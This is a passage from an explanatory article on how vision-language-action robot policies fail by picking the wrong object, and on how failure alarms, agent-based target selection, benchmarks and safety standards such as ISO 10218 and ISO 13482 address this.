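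The mix of failures also varies between tests, which affects what a failure detector can learn. On LIBERO-X, a benchmark with altered scenes and tasks, 37 per cent of GR00T's failures involved the wrong object. These failures began after 5.8 seconds on average, compared with 12 seconds for failed grasps, so a detector has less time to react. On the real robot, wrong objects accounted for 1.2 per cent of failures and failed grasps for 57 per cent. In the tests with partly hidden objects, wrong objects accounted for at most 2 per cent. A detector trained mostly on dropped and missed objects may therefore learn little about confident mistakes such as picking the wrong object, and this weakness would hardly lower its overall score.

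In one encouraging example, a simulated robot was about to put a bowl in the right-hand compartment of a rack instead of the left. VLA-TuG raised an alarm before it did, and the robot succeeded after a correction towards the left. Podolinsky and colleagues present this as a demonstration and did not measure how often such corrections work.

They also calculate how far an operator can trust an alarm. Let $f$ be the share of attempts that fail, $\alpha$ the highest false-alarm rate and $\beta$ the lowest share of failures caught in time. Then

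$$P(\text{failure} \mid \text{alarm}) \ge \frac{f\beta}{f\beta + (1-f)\alpha}$$

In one setting, the limit on the false-alarm rate, $\alpha$, was 0.2 and the minimum detection rate, $\beta$, was 0.35. About 58 per cent of attempts in the LIBERO-X data failed, so at least 71 per cent of alarms should be genuine. If only one attempt in 20 fails, as one would hope in a care home, the guaranteed share of genuine alarms falls to 8 per cent. Staff who hear mostly false alarms may start to ignore them. The two rates are also hard to guarantee. The method could certify them in seven of 14 runs. On unseen tasks, the false-alarm limit held in five of those seven runs and the minimum detection rate in four.

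### Naming the target before the arm moves

A separate component can choose the object and leave the movement to the policy, as in the MANIPSCOPE experiment where an AI agent picked the target. In *Harness VLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a larger system of this kind. A general-purpose AI agent interprets the request, finds the target with a depth camera, and moves the arm close to it with ordinary controllers. A frozen VLA takes over for contact, such as gripping a carton or turning a tap. The agent then inspects the result and can try again.

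On LIBERO-PRO, the better of two agents achieved 82.4 per cent success, while the VLA it used, a version of π0.5, achieved 50 per cent alone. On tasks with exchanged object positions, the agent raised average success from 48 to 80 per cent. Choosing the target explains only part of the gain, since the agent could also reposition the arm and retry failed grasps.

The agent had also practised each task beforehand in one version of the scene. It stored a successful sequence of steps, with instructions for finding each object rather than fixed coordinates. Without these stored lessons, its success rate in the Goal suite was 79 per cent with changed requests, but only 31 per cent with exchanged positions. The VLA alone succeeded 42 per cent of the time with exchanged positions, so adding an unprepared agent can lower a robot's success rate.

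A mistake by the agent can also affect every later step. If it labels the almond milk as cow's milk, the controllers will bring the arm to the wrong jug and the VLA may grip it perfectly. Zhang and colleagues' system keeps a record of known errors, including closing the gripper on nothing and wrongly concluding that a step has succeeded. In one attempt, the agent noticed on the way to the basket that the gripper was empty, went back and picked up the cream cheese. It could see that the gripper was empty, but it would have no such sign if the gripper were holding the wrong jug.

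The carer could help here if the robot outlined the jug on a screen, showed its name and waited for approval. The benchmark runs had no such step, so they don't show how many errors people would catch. Suppose the agent chooses the wrong jug once in 50 requests and the carer notices nine out of ten of these mistakes. One request in 500 would still go wrong, and the carer would have to check about 50 targets for each mistake, which makes it hard to keep paying attention. It may be better to ask for approval only when a mistake would be serious or hard to undo.

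Approval also works only if the arm goes to the approved object. The robot should therefore check what it is holding before it pours. This check would fit easily into Zhang and colleagues' design, because the VLA works in short bursts and then returns control to the agent.

### Tests before deployment

For the robot with the milk, a useful test would swap the jugs, request each one from the same starting arrangement, and remove the requested jug to see whether the robot stops. The tester should record which jug the robot takes as well as whether it delivers a full glass. *RoboSemanticBench* (2026) isolates the choice in a similar way. The task is always to move one block into an answer zone, but the right block depends on a question and on which answer each block stands for in that episode, so no colour or position is always correct.

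Tests that only reword the request can favour a policy that ignores language. *Colosseum V2* (2026) found that rewording changed the success rate of an imitation policy called ACT by less than 1 per cent, and suggests that ACT may ignore language. Rewording lowered π0.5's success rate much more, and π0.5 lost most of its success when given another task's instruction or random words. A drop with another task's instruction could even be a good sign, if the robot was carrying out the new request while the test still scored the old one.

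To be 95 per cent confident that a robot's probability $p$ of choosing wrongly is below one in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 independent trials without a mistake. This is because the robot passes $n$ such trials with probability $(1-p)^n$. Even then, the result applies only to arrangements and requests like those in the trials.

Chen, Manchester and Chen (2026), in *Position*, argue that current tests cannot establish whether VLAs perform physical reasoning. They separate a policy's understanding of the scene and request, $z^{\text{sem}}$, from physical facts such as weight and friction, $z^{\text{phys}}$. In their view, the field assumes that

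$$\pi(a \mid z^{\text{sem}}, z^{\text{phys}}) \approx \pi(a \mid z^{\text{sem}})$$

A success rate cannot confirm that knowing what things are is enough to decide how to move them, because a robot may succeed through physical understanding, by matching the scene to a familiar one, or because the test resembles its training. An object can also be new to the robot data but familiar from web images, which makes it hard to tell where any generalisation came from. Most benchmarks contain only feasible and safe requests, so they would not reveal whether robot training had removed a model's ability to recognise a dangerous instruction.

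The proposed remedy is to vary one factor at a time. A tester could ask for "the heavier cup" when two cups look alike, then record separately whether the robot chooses correctly and whether it lifts the cup without spilling.

Several objections to the paper seem fair. Its title says that VLAs "cannot be verified", but its proposal implies that better tests could settle much of the question. Its argument that web images and text leave out the effects of actions is weaker for a complete VLA, which also trains on robot movements. Benchmarks such as MANIPSCOPE and RoboSemanticBench already separate some wrong choices from poor execution. For a narrow job that testers can cover thoroughly, a buyer arguably needs only reliable behaviour, not an explanation of it. An explanation becomes more valuable when the robot will meet objects and requests that nobody tested.

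Safety standards focus on the risk of injury. ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots, revised in 2025, includes requirements for protective stops and for limiting speed and contact force near people. A robot could stay within these limits and still serve the wrong milk. ISO 13482, published in 2014 for personal care robots, requires designers to ensure that a robot's wrong decisions do not create an unacceptable risk of harm. This could cover the almond milk if the designers considered allergies when they assessed the risks. However, a general duty to control risk is much less specific than a test of whether the robot takes the jug it was asked for.
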